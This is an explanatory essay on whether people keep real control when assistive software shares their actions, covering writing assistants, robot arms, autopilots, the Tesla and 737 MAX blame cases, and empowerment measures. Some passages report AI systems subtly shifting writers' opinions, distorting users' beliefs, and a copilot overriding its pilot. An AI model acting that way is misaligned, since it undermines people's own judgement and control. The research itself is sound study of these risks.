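Many philosophers would look for endorsement. On structural accounts of autonomy, a person is autonomous if she now approves of the attitude she acts on and it fits with the rest of her mind, however she came to have it. A writer who reads through her finished essay and agrees with all of it counts as autonomous, even if an opinionated assistant moved her towards the view it expresses.

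Other philosophers think a person's history matters too, and Alfred Mele's thought experiments show why. In one, manipulators replace the values of Sally, an exceptionally kind woman, with those of Chuck, a killer, while she sleeps. The next day Sally plans a murder, approves of the plan and carries it out. Many people judge that Chuck is responsible for his murders but that Sally isn't responsible for hers. If her attitudes now match his, a structural account has trouble explaining the difference.

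Defenders of structural accounts can reply that Sally's new values clash with whatever remains of her old character. That may work for a personality transplant, but it wouldn't explain what could be wrong with a writing assistant changing someone's opinion. Someone whose opinion of standardised testing moves by half a point can usually fit the new opinion in with her others easily, so if anything is wrong with the change, it is how the change happened.

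John Christman's historical account of autonomy, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, offers a test of whether the person is the one who decides. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational.

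We could apply this to an opinion by replaying a writer's session to her with the slanted suggestions marked. She might say that one of them reminded her of something she already believed, in which case the view is still hers. Or she might be annoyed that she had adopted an argument only because it appeared while she was hesitating. We can't tell from the experiments with warnings which reaction is typical, because nobody showed participants which of their thoughts the assistant had prompted. Reading suggestions while still working out what to say may also interfere with the reflection that Christman's test relies on.

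The test has two problems. Her reaction could depend on accidents, such as her mood or who shows her the replay. People can also reject a process and keep its result. Someone may love being able to play the piano but hate the way her teacher drilled her, and nobody would conclude that her playing isn't hers. Christman later put more weight on whether a person would feel alienated from the attitude itself when she reflected on its history. This handles the piano case better, but it still relies on a hypothetical reaction.

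### Four cases side by side

These conditions give different results in different systems. In the first case, a woman uses a robot arm at α = 0.5. She wants the canteen straight ahead, but the software is steering the arm toward the cup, 60° to her right. To move the arm straight ahead, she has to push 60° to the left, and the arm then moves at half speed. She can't send it more than a right angle away from the cup unless the software changes its estimate of what she wants. If she lets go, the arm keeps moving toward the cup because half of the machine's command remains, unless the designers have made the arm wait for her.

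The other cases are the silent change from "ill" to "I'll", a motorised steering wheel that the driver can overpower, and an essay written with an opinionated assistant.

| | Could she make a difference? | Did she know of the change? | Could she refuse it? | Did she get what she intended? | Did she form the intention independently? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick arm at α = 0.5 | Yes, within limits | Partly, because the arm veers | Yes, with effort | Only if the software infers the right object or she compensates | Yes |
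| Silent autocorrection | Yes, by using another word or undoing the change | No | Only if she spots it | No | Yes |
| Steering wheel she can overpower | Yes | Yes, through her hands | Yes, by pushing harder | Yes, if she reacts in time | Yes |
| Essay with an opinionated assistant | Yes, in every sentence | She saw the suggestions but probably not the slant | She could refuse each suggestion, but perhaps not its influence | Yes, by the time she finished | Doubtful |

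The driver comes closest to being the one who decides, even though she is the only one who has to push against a motor, because she knows what the motor is doing and can overpower it. The woman with the arm could come nearly as close once she learns to exaggerate her pushes, but she has to discover that for herself.

The keyboard user knew what she wanted to say but sent something else, and she would correct the message at once if somebody showed it to her. Showing the essay writer her essay would change nothing, because she published what she meant and now agrees with it. It is less certain that the essay writer has a problem, but if she does, it is harder to detect and correct.

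A person therefore decides an outcome only if her choices make a difference to it, but that is not enough. She also has to know enough to use that power, and the keyboard user did not. Independence is more a matter of degree. Nobody forms intentions entirely alone, and a writer who takes one argument from an assistant has still decided what to publish.

### Friends, editors and power steering

Singling out machines may seem unfair if nobody forms intentions or acts entirely alone. Friends give us ideas, editors rewrite our sentences, and power steering changes the force a driver applies to the wheels.

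But these influences work in different ways. A driver soon learns how power steering responds, because it doesn't depend on a guess about where she wants to go. A good editor marks the changes and returns the text for approval. A writer could reasonably complain if her editor secretly changed a sentence and published it under her name, even if the new sentence was better. The comparison with editors and tools therefore supports machines whose contribution people can see or learn to predict. Friends are a closer match for the opinionated assistant, since we often don't notice how they influence us, which is a reason not to say that every influenced writer has lost control.

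A stronger reply is that sensible people delegate. A taxi passenger gives the address and lets the driver choose the route. Wood argues that people can control even a system they cannot interrupt, by setting limits beforehand. His example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its operators can keep it away from building sites, or use it only when civilians are unlikely to be driving heavy machinery. Wood calls systems that carry out their user's will in this way "will-extending", as opposed to "will-offloading".

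The same reasoning applies to a disabled user who picks the cup on a screen and lets the arm find its own path. She has decided what matters to her and delegated the rest. It doesn't apply to the person who wanted the marshmallow, because nobody asked which bite he wanted. Wood also assumes that the operators know the system's limitations and choose the constraints. Someone who has never seen the threshold at which her keyboard replaces a word, and couldn't change it anyway, has delegated very little.

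People who make the final decision can still lose much of their control over it at earlier steps. *Does the human still make the decision?*, a blog post by benjosaur, who builds technology in government, gives the example of public consultations. If AI sorts thousands of responses into themes, officials still choose the policy, but the choice of themes affects which policies seem reasonable. The post suggests that automating a step takes nothing from the person if there was only one correct way to do it. By this standard, changing "teh" to "the" is harmless, but choosing the themes is not. The word "ill" is harder to classify, because it has one correct reading but only the person who typed it knows which.

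### What silence changes

A system can alter a person's action without telling them and still leave them in control, as the surgeon's tremor filter shows. But announcing a change doesn't preserve control if the person is too weak to resist it.

What a person learns about the machine's actions affects how much of her control she can use. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reproduces an old scale of automation that partly reflects this. At the seventh, eighth and ninth of its ten levels, the computer does the whole job. At the seventh it informs the human afterwards, at the eighth it does so only if the human asks, and at the ninth it decides what the human should know. Tsamados and colleagues criticise the scale, partly because it gives little detail on how people and machines communicate in practice.

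When autocorrection silently changes a word, the keyboard user can still retype it or switch the feature off, but she has no reason to do either. She also can't learn to compensate for the change, as the woman with the robot arm can, or knowingly accept it as part of how she writes. Whoever reads the message will reasonably assume that she chose the word.

How much a silent change matters depends partly on what the person can see afterwards. If a robotic arm picks up the wrong object, she can see the mistake, but a converted gene name can sit unnoticed in a spreadsheet for years. It also depends on whether she has agreed to changes of that kind and whether this one fits what she meant. If both are true, she may still be just as much the one who decided. But when the change is made, the only evidence that it fits is the software's estimate, and the only person who could check that estimate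 doesn't know about the change.

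## Who is held responsible when a shared action does harm?

If a silent change does harm, the person who didn't know about it may still get the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, she absorbs the blame for a system she barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation. Nominal control makes this easy because everyone already regards her as the one acting.

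### The nearest human

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the aircraft themselves. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, when he should have lowered it. The wings' angle to the oncoming air eventually became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, so the right move seemed to make things worse. For part of the descent, one pilot pushed his stick forward while another pulled his back, and neither could feel what the other was doing.

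French investigators described the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the pilots' training and responses as causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Elish attributes this focus partly to how regulators certify autopilots. They count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so by that standard a failed handover can only be the pilot's failure. US regulations also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does.

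The operator doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while showing technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the public heard about the accidents almost two years after the first overdose, after months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer. By contrast, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief quickly suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking had been off.

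Elish chose these cases to explain an idea, so they don't show how common moral crumple zones are. The operators also bore some blame. The Air France pilots had enough height and time to recover, and the Uber driver was looking down shortly before the impact.

### How observers divide blame

Awad et al. (2020) tested whether people tend to blame the human. Participants read about a car with a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility for a pedestrian's death on a 100-point scale. In some stories the human drove and the machine supervised, while others reversed these roles.

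When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more, by about 17 points in each of the first two studies. Sharing control also reduced the machine's blame. Its blame score was 75.6 when the car drove itself into a pedestrian, but fell to 59.5 if a human supervisor had also failed to intervene, and to 48.5 if the human was driving and the machine failed to intervene.

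The gap in blame between human and machine was much smaller in later studies, though. It was 10.7 points in the fourth study and only 2.6 in the fifth, which had 2,000 participants, by far the most of any. The human received more blame in all five, so people probably do lean towards blaming the human, but perhaps not by much.

Awad and colleagues found that participants blamed the machine less when it shared the car with a human than when it shared the car with a second machine, although the drivers behaved identically. Some of this reduction may also be fair, because a company that makes both machines is responsible for two mistakes, rather than the one it is responsible for when the other driver is human.

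Beckers and colleagues (2022) later found that people mainly blamed the driver of a partly automated car even when they recognised that automation had made her less able to avoid the crash. This finding is closer to Elish's worry.

### A system missing from the manual

After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, much of the blame moved from the pilots to the manufacturer. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, an adjustment known as pitch trim.

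MCAS relied on a single sensor and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The pilots could reverse the movement with a thumb switch, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switch. The software followed fixed rules written by engineers and used no machine learning.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610. The crew countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The pilots could see that something was changing the trim, because the trim wheels turned whenever the stabiliser moved, but they had no indication of what it was.

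After this crash, Boeing told pilots about the system and referred them to an existing procedure for switching off the electric trim. In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 switched it off but couldn't move the stabiliser enough by hand. When they switched the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died.

Boeing at first pointed to Lion Air's maintenance and to whether its pilots had followed procedure. Indonesian investigators found mistakes in both, but their final report in 2019 also listed Boeing's reliance on one sensor, its assumptions about how pilots would respond and information missing from the manuals. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the US aviation regulator, and admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the regulator about MCAS.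 Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury acquitted him. The flight crews' role remained in dispute, and American and French investigators later objected that Ethiopia's final report included too little about how the crew had flown the aircraft.

### A third of the fault

The driver in *Benavides v. Tesla* knew that his car was steering itself. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Tesla's Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

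McGee also had his foot on the accelerator. According to Marquette University Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* (2026), evidence at the trial showed that pressing this pedal overrode the cruise control but did not switch off automatic steering, emergency braking or collision warnings. McGee had therefore overridden only part of Autopilot, since he was setting the speed while it kept steering.

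In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It found that Tesla's design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Tesla's damages came to about $243 million: $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which were against Tesla alone. The first two amounts are Tesla's 33% share of about $129 million in total compensation. McGee had settled separately with the plaintiffs.

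Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The case then went to a federal appeals court. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $128 million.

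A single verdict is weak evidence of how other juries would decide, and few juries have decided such cases. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that Tesla tends to settle them shortly before trial. One of the settled cases concerned a Model S driver who died in California in 2023 when the car hit a fire engine with Autopilot on. Before the settlement, the judge found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to go forward.

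### What the log shows about Katy

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential road in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, who was 76. Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) reports that the driver, who was delivering food, told police the car had been in Full Self-Driving mode. This system can steer, change lanes and obey traffic signals, but Tesla requires the driver to stay fully attentive. The driver said he had changed the music on the touchscreen and eventually "passed out".

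The car's data corrected this account. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirms that the driver had engaged the system but states that he overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. Without the data, people might have believed that the software chose that speed.

According to court records described in Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash*, the driver pressed the accelerator as the car approached a stop sign, carrying the car through the intersection. Seconds later, the software signalled and began a left turn towards his next delivery. He pressed the accelerator again, and the car went straight on. FOX 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident* reports that the pedal reached the floor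 within six seconds. He never touched the brake in the minute before the crash, and investigators found no mechanical fault.

Fortune (2026) wrote that the override suggested the software was not to blame. The NTSB's preliminary findings of 15 July did not go that far, and the agency had not yet determined the probable cause.

The log shows what the driver's foot did, but this has several possible explanations. He may have wanted to go faster. Investigators found that he had searched for phrases such as "Tesla FSD too timid", according to ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026). The searches make it plausible that he pressed the pedal deliberately at the stop sign, but they are weaker evidence that he meant to keep it on the floor while heading for a house. He may instead have panicked and pressed the wrong pedal, as Electrek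 thinks. Or he may have lost consciousness, as he said. Tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, but people can faint for other reasons.

The delivery driver may instead have expected the car to keep steering. According to Electrek, Full Self-Driving is designed to let a driver control the speed with the pedal while the software handles the turns. The Marquette University Law School piece comparing the crash with *Benavides* expresses uncertainty about how the system responds to the accelerator, and the driver may have been uncertain too.

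Prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter, which in Texas requires recklessness, meaning that he knew of a serious risk and consciously disregarded it. The data would show the same full press of the accelerator whether he was reckless, confused or unconscious. If he was awake and knew which pedal he was pressing, he had effective control over the speed, because the car responded to the pedal as he intended.

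*Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) reports that Avila's family has sued both the driver and Tesla. The family's lawyers say the manslaughter charge doesn't change their approach. Even if a criminal court convicts the driver, a civil jury could assign part of the fault to Tesla, as the jury in Miami did.

### Who counts as the driver?

Autopilot and Full Self-Driving are both partial automation, or Level 2 on a scale from SAE International, a technical standards body. The NTSB notes that under SAE's definition, the driver is fully responsible for driving while the system helps with steering and speed. SAE's scale isn't law, but American traffic law also generally treats the person behind the wheel as the driver. Prosecutors in Los Angeles County charged a Tesla driver over a crash that killed two people, and The Star's *As a criminal case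 against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023) describes the case as probably the first US felony case against a driver using such a system.

The manufacturer can still be liable in a civil case if its product was defective or it failed to warn of a danger. American law can therefore treat someone as the driver in a traffic offence and also make the carmaker pay for part of the harm.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can be authorised as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. While its self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" and can't be prosecuted for how the car drives, for example for speeding. The company behind the feature is responsible for the driving and answers to the regulator, while the user remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car signals her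 to take over, she has a set period to do so, after which she is legally the driver again. The Act also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way that could mislead people into thinking it drives itself.

This protects the user from becoming a moral crumple zone while the car is driving, but drivers using partial automation remain as responsible as before. Under the Act, responsibility depends on who is driving at each moment. That suits traded control, but when a driver and a motor turn the same steering wheel, both are driving, and a criminal court still holds the driver wholly responsible.

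### Should the operator answer for it?

There are good reasons to hold the operator responsible. Autopilot didn't force McGee to look away from the road. He knew he was supposed to watch it, and anyone can see the danger of searching for a phone at 62 mph. He may no longer have been able to stop the car by the time it reached the intersection, but he was responsible for putting himself in that position. Drivers already tend to become less attentive as they get used to partial automation, and they would have even less reason to watch the road if they could avoid all responsibility by blaming the software. Elish also accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines can't answer to society in a way that serves justice. But she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the designer's.

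However, the threat of punishment can only make operators better at things they are able to do. It couldn't have helped the Lion Air pilots identify a system that their manual didn't mention. Drivers can face a milder version of this problem. In 2023, a Tesla using Full Self-Driving killed Johna Story, a 71-year-old woman who was directing traffic around earlier crashes in blinding sun on an Arizona highway. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that the US road-safety regulator later found other crashes in which the system had failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or had warned the driver too late. A driver watching the road can see the glare, but she may not know that it has impaired the car's cameras.

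Blaming only the operator also leaves the design unchanged. The best argument for making companies pay is that a manufacturer can change every car of a model, whereas a driver who learns from a crash makes only one car safer. The three attorneys general argue that very large punitive damages discourage innovation that benefits society, which is a reason to limit the damages but not to excuse the company.

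Dividing the fault, as the Miami jury did, seems fairer than choosing between the driver and the manufacturer. It lets a jury hold the driver responsible for what she knowingly did and the company for what it led her to expect. But a criminal court can't divide guilt by percentage, and usually only the driver is prosecuted.

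## How can a person's control be measured and protected?

A jury that assigns a driver two thirds of the fault has to judge what he could have done differently, and a log of pedal presses is only part of the evidence. Researchers can learn more about this if they have recorded both the commands and the executed actions and can run the machine again.

### The angle between command and action

The simplest measure is the angle between the direction a person pushes and the direction the machine moves, which Collier and colleagues call the disagreement angle. It is 0° when a robot arm goes exactly where the user pushes and 180° when it goes the opposite way. A robot can calculate it continuously during a task, and Collier and colleagues suggest using it to monitor and maintain the user's sense of agency. They think it may track only the user's immediate feeling of agency, not their considered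 judgement of it.

The angle is a poor measure of actual control. It can be large when the machine is serving the person's goal, as with the surgeon's tremor filter. A woman who has learned to push 60° to the left to make the arm go straight ahead also has a large angle, but she gets what she wants. Someone who has given up on the canteen and pushes along with an arm heading for the cup has lost control, yet the angle is near 0°. When a writer taps a suggested sentence, there is no gap to measure, even if the suggestion shaped her intention.

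To show when help arrived during a movement, Javdani and colleagues divided the size of the machine's contribution by the size of the user's input at each point. *SARI* (2022), which describes a robot that learns to assist over repeated use, reports "opposing time", the share of a task during which the person and robot act in opposite directions. A low share can mean either that the person agrees with the robot or that they have given up opposing it.

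### Replaying the commands

A counterfactual test comes closer to measuring control. Researchers record a person's commands, replay them with the assistance switched off or altered, and count how often the outcome changes.

Suppose a woman uses a robot arm 100 times to fetch a cup or a canteen. She wants each about half the time and names her choice before each attempt. With assistance, the arm always brings back one of the two. A researcher then feeds the same commands to a simulation of the arm without assistance.

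| Result without assistance | Attempts | What she had asked for |
|---|---|---|
| The same object | 70 | That object |
| No object | 18 | The object she got with assistance |
| The other object | 8 | The object she got with assistance |
| The other object | 4 | The other object |

Assistance changed the outcome in 30 of the 100 attempts. In 26 it got her what she had asked for, and in four it overrode commands that would have succeeded. A researcher who hadn't recorded her choices couldn't tell the two kinds of change apart.

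She also had effective control over which object she got, because she asked for different objects and got the right one 96 times. If she had asked for the cup every time, the same success rate would be much weaker evidence of control, since an arm that always went to the cup would do even better. To test her control in that case, the researcher would have to leave the assistance on, change the commands to pushes towards the canteen, and see where the arm went.

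Replays can mislead because people adapt to the help they are getting. An earlier experiment using the same method as Javdani and colleagues, reported in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), found that some users learned to give only minimal input and let the constant assistance do the rest. Replaying those small inputs without assistance would barely move the arm, making the users look more helpless than they were. Fresh attempts without assistance avoid this problem, but then the commands differ as well as the assistance.

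Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, recommends a similar test for devices that people control with brain signals. Researchers would keep the decoded neural evidence the same and change only how the software uses it. For example, they could convert the speech sounds decoded from one attempted sentence into text without completion, with automatic completion, and with completion that is limited when the evidence is weak. Any differences between the three texts would then come from the assistance, not from changes in the brain signal. Separating the two matters because a speech implant can become faster through better decoding or bolder guessing, and only better decoding brings the text closer to what the speaker tried to say. Nagarajan has not run the test, and because it would use a recording, it couldn't show how the speaker would have reacted to seeing different words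 on the screen.

### Overrides and second thoughts

Outside a laboratory, it is easier to count how often people override or undo a machine's actions. But a low rate may mean that the machine is usually right, that people don't notice its mistakes, or that correcting them is too much trouble. The man with the speech implant left many mistakes uncorrected, so a count of his corrections would make the decoder look much more accurate than it was. A high rate is just as ambiguous, because people override a machine more often both when it makes more mistakes and when overriding is easy.

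Another measure is whether the person stands by the result. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In separate data from users who had left feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Yet some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

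A rating given some days later is therefore probably more useful than one given at the time. It still can't reveal a change in the opinion on which the person bases the rating, such as the essay writers' shift on standardised testing.

### Undo, dials and guided steps

The simplest way to protect control is to mark each change and let the person undo it. General warnings about bias did not protect writers from the influence of opinionated assistants, but when each altered word is marked, the user can see exactly what to check. Undoing changes can take a lot of work, and it works better for text than for physical actions, such as a robot spilling coffee.

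In *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me*, Khurana, Su and colleagues (2025) measured some of that work. Twenty people used two AI assistants in Google Sheets and in Figma, a design program that was new to all of them. AutoCopilot tried to carry out the whole task from a written request. GuidedCopilot listed the steps, with pictures of the relevant buttons, and offered to automate only the trivial steps. Before it automated them, users could correct the details it had taken from their request.

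Nobody fully completed a task with AutoCopilot. With GuidedCopilot, 11 participants completed the spreadsheet tasks and six completed the design tasks. Participants made 192 trial-and-error attempts with AutoCopilot, and about three quarters of these involved undoing its mistakes. They made 89 with GuidedCopilot, mostly to refine their work, and 15% were to correct the automation. Of the 20 participants, 18 felt more in control with GuidedCopilot in Sheets and 16 felt more in control with it in Figma.

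The comparison favours guidance because the researchers built AutoCopilot to fail sometimes, as they thought real assistants did. It was prone to fail on the multi-part requests that the study's tasks required. A system that worked correctly would leave users much less to undo. Even so, six participants, most of them men who worked in computer science, preferred AutoCopilot. One said he just wanted "to get the work done". The study is good evidence for step-by-step help when automation is unreliable, but weaker evidence that people want it when automation works.

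Designers can also let the user set the level of assistance. When Collier and colleagues gave people a dial for the assistance weight (α), only 15.6% of attempts included a change large enough for people to notice. They also cite an experiment by Gopinath, Jain and Argall in which users who customised the assistance chose settings that performed worse than the best one, even after trying it. Those choices were a failure only if the users wanted the best performance. Cooperative steering in cars needs no dial, since the driver changes her share of the steering with the hands she is already using.

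### Restoring the feeling without the control

A designer who relies on users' ratings may make users feel more in control without giving them more control. Davis, Abbott and Stuart (2025), in *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*, studied an artificial hand that the user closes by pulling a cable with the opposite shoulder. The user can also feel the grip through the cable. Twenty people without limb differences used a shoulder harness to control a virtual version of such a hand. When an object began to slip, software tightened the grip after a delay of 0 to 600 milliseconds, or not at all.

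Immediate help worked best, reducing the slip by an average of 25 centimetres. But of the times when help was given, participants' sense of agency was highest when it came after 400 or 500 milliseconds, close to their median reaction time of 380 milliseconds. At 500 milliseconds, the help reduced the slip by only 2.5 centimetres. At every delay, participants felt less in control than they did without help. At 600 milliseconds, the help no longer measurably reduced the slip, yet participants believed it had improved their performance.

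A designer who chose the 500-millisecond delay would give up more than 22 centimetres of improvement to preserve the user's feeling of control. That feeling may be partly accurate, because the delay gives the user the first chance to act. But the delay changed how the help felt more than it changed the user's power to resist it, because the software tightened the grip by the same amount at every delay and she could always counteract it with her shoulder.

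Researchers can distinguish people's actual control from their feeling of control by giving them a goal the machine doesn't expect. In this experiment, they could have asked participants to let some of the objects fall. The software's grip was strong enough to stop an object from falling even if the user did nothing, so she would have had to open the hand against that grip. How often she succeeded would measure her control over the hand, regardless of what she felt. The same test would suit early braking, because the drivers who experienced it as their own action were in a simulator where they always wanted to slow down.

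### Rewarding what the person can do

Some researchers train software to increase the person's power over the future. They measure this power as empowerment, a quantity from information theory:

empowerment = maximum of [H(future) − H(future | her actions)]

H stands for uncertainty, measured in bits. The first term is how varied the future could be, and the second is the variety that remains once her actions are known, which she doesn't control. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can bring about. A woman who can direct a robot arm to any of eight objects has 3 bits of empowerment over the choice, but she has none if the arm ends at the cup whichever way she pushes.

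This objective is attractive because the software doesn't have to guess the person's goal. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) first tested it on a simulated person in a grid, trapped by four blocks that only the assistant could move. One assistant tried to infer which of two squares the person wanted to reach. It always succeeded when the person's goal was one of the two, but only 55% of the time when it wasn't, because it sometimes put a block on that goal. An assistant that maximised empowerment always succeeded, though the person took an average of 4.8 steps instead of 2.6.

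They then asked 20 people to play *Lunar Lander* with two software copilots, neither of which could see the landing site. One copilot was rewarded for keeping the spacecraft easy to control. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so the software estimated it by simulating ten random continuations and measuring how widely the final positions varied. Players landed successfully in 33% of games with this copilot and 17% with the other. They also rated their control higher, at 4.7 against 3.6 out of 7, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Players' comments suggested that the copilot steadied the craft but took away some of their control over the side thrusters. They had less control over individual movements but more over where they landed, which was what they cared about.

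When Du and colleagues set the bonus too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, which left the spacecraft able to go almost anywhere but kept it from landing.

Newer work tries to reward influence that people would use. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) counts only the influence a person has through her current way of acting, not through every action open to her. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to an assistant that suggests code. They trained it to complete text that a language model can predict with confidence and to stop when the next words become uncertain, on the theory that the programmer has a decision to make there.

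In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than one whose suggestions stopped at a fixed maximum length. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion (9.6 against 12.9). The deletions are a useful check because they show what people kept after working with the code. But the assistant's suggestions were about half as long, which may explain some of the difference. Predictable text can also matter to the writer. A model that predicts "Christmas" whenever a festival is mentioned would fill in that word even where an Indian writer meant a different festival.

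*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that empowerment can favour the wrong design. For example, one control panel might let a user fetch any of four objects, while another fetches nothing but lets her set a lamp to any of 1,024 colours. The first gives her 2 bits of empowerment and the second 10, so software that maximised empowerment would choose the lamp panel.

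They also examine "goal revelation", which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. It has a different flaw. If someone rewired an arm so that asking for the cup brought the canteen, asking for the canteen brought the block, and asking for the block brought the cup, an observer could still work out every request, but the user would never get what she asked for.

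A third measure, developed by Heitzig and Potham, avoids both problems by using the probability that the user would achieve each possible goal if she pursued it. It raises each probability to a power greater than 1, adds the results and takes the base-2 logarithm. With a power of 2, an arm that fetches any of three requested objects with probability 0.9 scores log₂(3 × 0.81), or about 1.3. An arm that always fetches the cup scores log₂(1), which is 0, even though it never fails a user who wants the cup. Somebody still has to list the goals that count, and a robot that scores well on fetching cups and canteens may be useless to a person who wants to push a block aside. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the three measures is a safe objective by itself.

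Giving the user more power can reduce the power of people around her. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues simulated assistants that moved boxes for one person while a bystander pursued other goals. Compared with assistants that acted at random, those that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. An assistant that instead inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96% of layouts. Rewarding the assistant for both people's empowerment often helped the bystander, but the user reached fewer goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes combining the power of everyone affected, based on the goals they might have, which makes the trade-off explicit but doesn't remove it.

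### When should the machine ask?

Nagarajan proposes that brain-computer interfaces determine when to ask users what they want based on how uncertain the users' intent is and what is at stake, while also considering their fatigue and goals. If the evidence is clear and the stakes are low, the software acts at once. If uncertainty is moderate, it shows alternatives or limits what it does. If uncertainty is high, or a mistake would be serious, it asks for explicit confirmation, does nothing or returns control to the user. A speech implant might say "tea, please" immediately but check with the user before telling a doctor to stop a treatment.

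The proposal is meant to prevent what Nagarajan calls neuroadaptive overfitting, in which an assistant keeps adjusting to signs of short-term success, such as quick acceptance, and drifts from what the user wants in the long run. Researchers would check whether speed or ease rises while an outcome they chose in advance falls, such as users' sense that the sentences are their own. They could also vary the amount of assistance, then withdraw it and see what people can still do.

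Nobody has yet tested whether this pacing works. It depends on the software detecting when it might be wrong, but a decoder that has learned to favour common phrases may have the highest confidence when it is replacing an unusual one. The pacing could also burden people with the weakest signals most, since the software would have low confidence more often.

That burden can be considerable. If the man with the speech implant had to spend two extra seconds confirming each of his 183,060 sentences, it would take him about 100 hours. This might be worthwhile for sentences about his medical care, but hardly for every reply to a friend. Ellis and colleagues also point out that questions interrupt people's work. *Assistive Agents Need Accessibility Alignment* (2026) warns that disabled users may be unable to supervise every decision. Some also can't check the answer they are asked to confirm, such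 as a blind person who uses an app to read a blurred prescription label.

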